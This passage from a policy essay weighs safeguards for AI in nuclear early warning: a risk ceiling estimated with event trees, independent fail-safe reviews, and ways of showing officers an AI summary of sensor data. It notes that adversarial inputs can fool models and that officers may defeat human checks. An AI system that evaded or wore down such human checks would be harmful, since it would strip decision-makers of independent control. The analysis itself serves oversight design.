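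Depp and Scharre would gain time by strengthening the forces that can survive a first strike. A defender of Perimeter could object that surviving submarines would be little use if nobody were left to order them to fire. Tougher communications and a clear line of succession would reduce this problem without letting sensors trigger a transfer of launch authority.

### A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch

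Saltini and Pan propose limiting the probability of an accidental launch to 1 in 10,000,000 a year, an idea they borrowed from civil nuclear regulation. In 1986 the American nuclear regulator set a goal that reactor accidents should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once in 1,000,000 years of operation. To explain why it sets a result rather than a method, the regulator has used the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by ripcord or automatic device.

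Analysts could not confirm from the historical record alone that the yearly risk of an accidental launch was below 1 in 10,000,000, because showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million years without one. They would have to estimate the risk with an event tree, which combines the probabilities of the individual events that could lead to a launch.

Suppose an AI system produces false threat data once every ten years. An automatic check, officers and a different kind of sensor each fail to catch 1 in 100 of the errors that reach them, and leaders launch in 1 of 10 cases that get past all three. The yearly risk is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 100 million, which is a tenth of the ceiling of 1 in 10 million. But if officers trust the automatic check and miss half of the errors that get past it, the risk rises to 1 in 2 million, five times the ceiling.

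A military could measure some of these probabilities. About 300 exercises without a miss would show with 95% confidence that officers miss fewer than 1 in 100 of the errors tested. The exercises would have to include cases in which the automatic check had failed, since those are the ones that matter. Developers replace AI models within months, and each replacement would mean repeating much of the work. An enemy who looks for inputs that fool the model can also raise its error rate far above the rate measured in tests.

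A deeper weakness of event trees is that they include only the faults somebody has thought of. Soviet engineers drawing up an event tree in 1982 would have needed a branch for sunlight reflecting off clouds to cover the false missile alarm of 1983. Reactor analysts face the same problem, but they can count failures across many similar pumps and valves. AI systems lack a comparable record, and a software update can change their behaviour. An absolute figure as small as 1 in 10,000,000 is therefore not believable for an AI system at present.

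Comparing designs is more realistic. Saltini and Pan suggest a broader goal: AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. In the example, the officers' misplaced trust makes an accident fifty times as likely, whatever the chance that leaders act on a false alarm. Analysts can therefore rank two designs without knowing that chance, as long as it is the same for both. They would also need a matching limit on the chance that a valid order fails, because a missile force that could never launch would meet the ceiling.

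Saltini and Pan think trying to quantify the risk is worthwhile even if governments cannot do it, or find that the lowest achievable risk is still too high, because the attempt will show how little a promise of human control guarantees by itself.

### Independent fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, proposed a different test in September 2026. In its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams calls on every nuclear state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These reviews are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how someone might use a nuclear weapon by accident, through a misunderstanding or without authority.

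Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She also notes that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI. A review could bring both groups together. It could also examine AI in intelligence, cyber operations and targeting, which most official promises of human control do not clearly cover.

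Reviewers can recommend a repair without estimating a probability. For example, they could report that the warning display and its backup relied on the same model. They might also find faults that no event tree includes, and they could see when individually acceptable tools had combined into an automated chain.

But a review has no pass mark, so a government can accept the report and change very little. Independent reviewers would be hard to find, because almost everyone with the necessary clearance and knowledge has worked for the organisations under review. The public would probably never see the findings. A review every few years would soon be out of date if contractors replaced the models every few months, so governments could also require a smaller review whenever a model, its data or its place in the chain changes. The two proposals would work better together, since reviewers can look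 for ways a system might fail and analysts can then estimate which matter most.

### An AI summary of early-warning data

A tool could read satellite and radar data and write a short summary for a warning officer, such as "five missiles, probably heading for the central United States, high confidence". None of the official promises clearly forbids this, because a person still assesses the warning and the President still decides.

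Suppose an officer needs four minutes to assess the sensor data by hand, one minute to read the summary, and two more to settle a disagreement. These times are invented, but they illustrate the trade-off the military would face.

| Arrangement | Time | Officers' skill | Independence from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the summary at once | 1 minute, or 5 if the officer also checks the sensors | Likely to fade | Little |
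| Exclude the tool | 4 minutes | Kept up by regular use | Complete |
| Run a separate manual channel | 4 minutes, or 6 if the channels disagree | Kept up in the manual team | Strong if the team uses separate data |
| Show the summary after the officer records a judgement | 5 minutes, or 7 if they disagree | Kept up by regular use | Strong at first, weaker once the officer sees the summary |

Showing the summary at once saves three minutes, which is a lot when a President may have no more than ten. But an officer who also checks the sensors takes five minutes, compared with four by hand, so showing the summary at once saves time only if the officer skips the check.

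Excluding the tool protects officers from its mistakes but also deprives them of its help. They might miss a pattern across hundreds of sensors or fall behind in a large and confusing attack. They would also still be exposed to errors in the older software that already processes the data.

A separate manual channel resembles the diverse backups that reactor regulators require. It is the most expensive option, because the military must staff and train a second team for every shift. Commanders also have to decide beforehand what to do when the channels disagree. If they report an attack only when both channels detect one, they will have fewer false alarms but miss more real attacks. Reporting an attack when either channel detects one has the opposite effect. If both teams use the same satellite, one misleading reading can fool them both.

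Officers could be required to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's summary. This needs no second team, but it gives up the tool's speed and uses the tool only as a check. Officers could defeat the purpose by typing "uncertain" every time to unlock the summary, much as nurses complete double-checks without thinking independently about the dose. Even a sincere first judgement may change once the officer sees the summary, as Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft survey showed.

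The record would at least show when an officer changed an answer and whether the change improved it. Over hundreds of exercises, the military would learn how often its officers catch the tool's errors and how often the tool catches theirs, which is one of the numbers missing from the event tree.

For an intercontinental attack, with 15 to 30 minutes of warning, it is probably best for officers to record their own judgement before seeing the summary, since this takes only one to three minutes longer than working by hand. A missile from a nearby submarine may not leave enough time, in which case the separate channel is better if the military can staff it. If it cannot, or if nobody has tested the tool on misleading data, officers would be safer without the summary. The same software could still check for faulty sensors on quiet days, when technicians have time to verify its findings.
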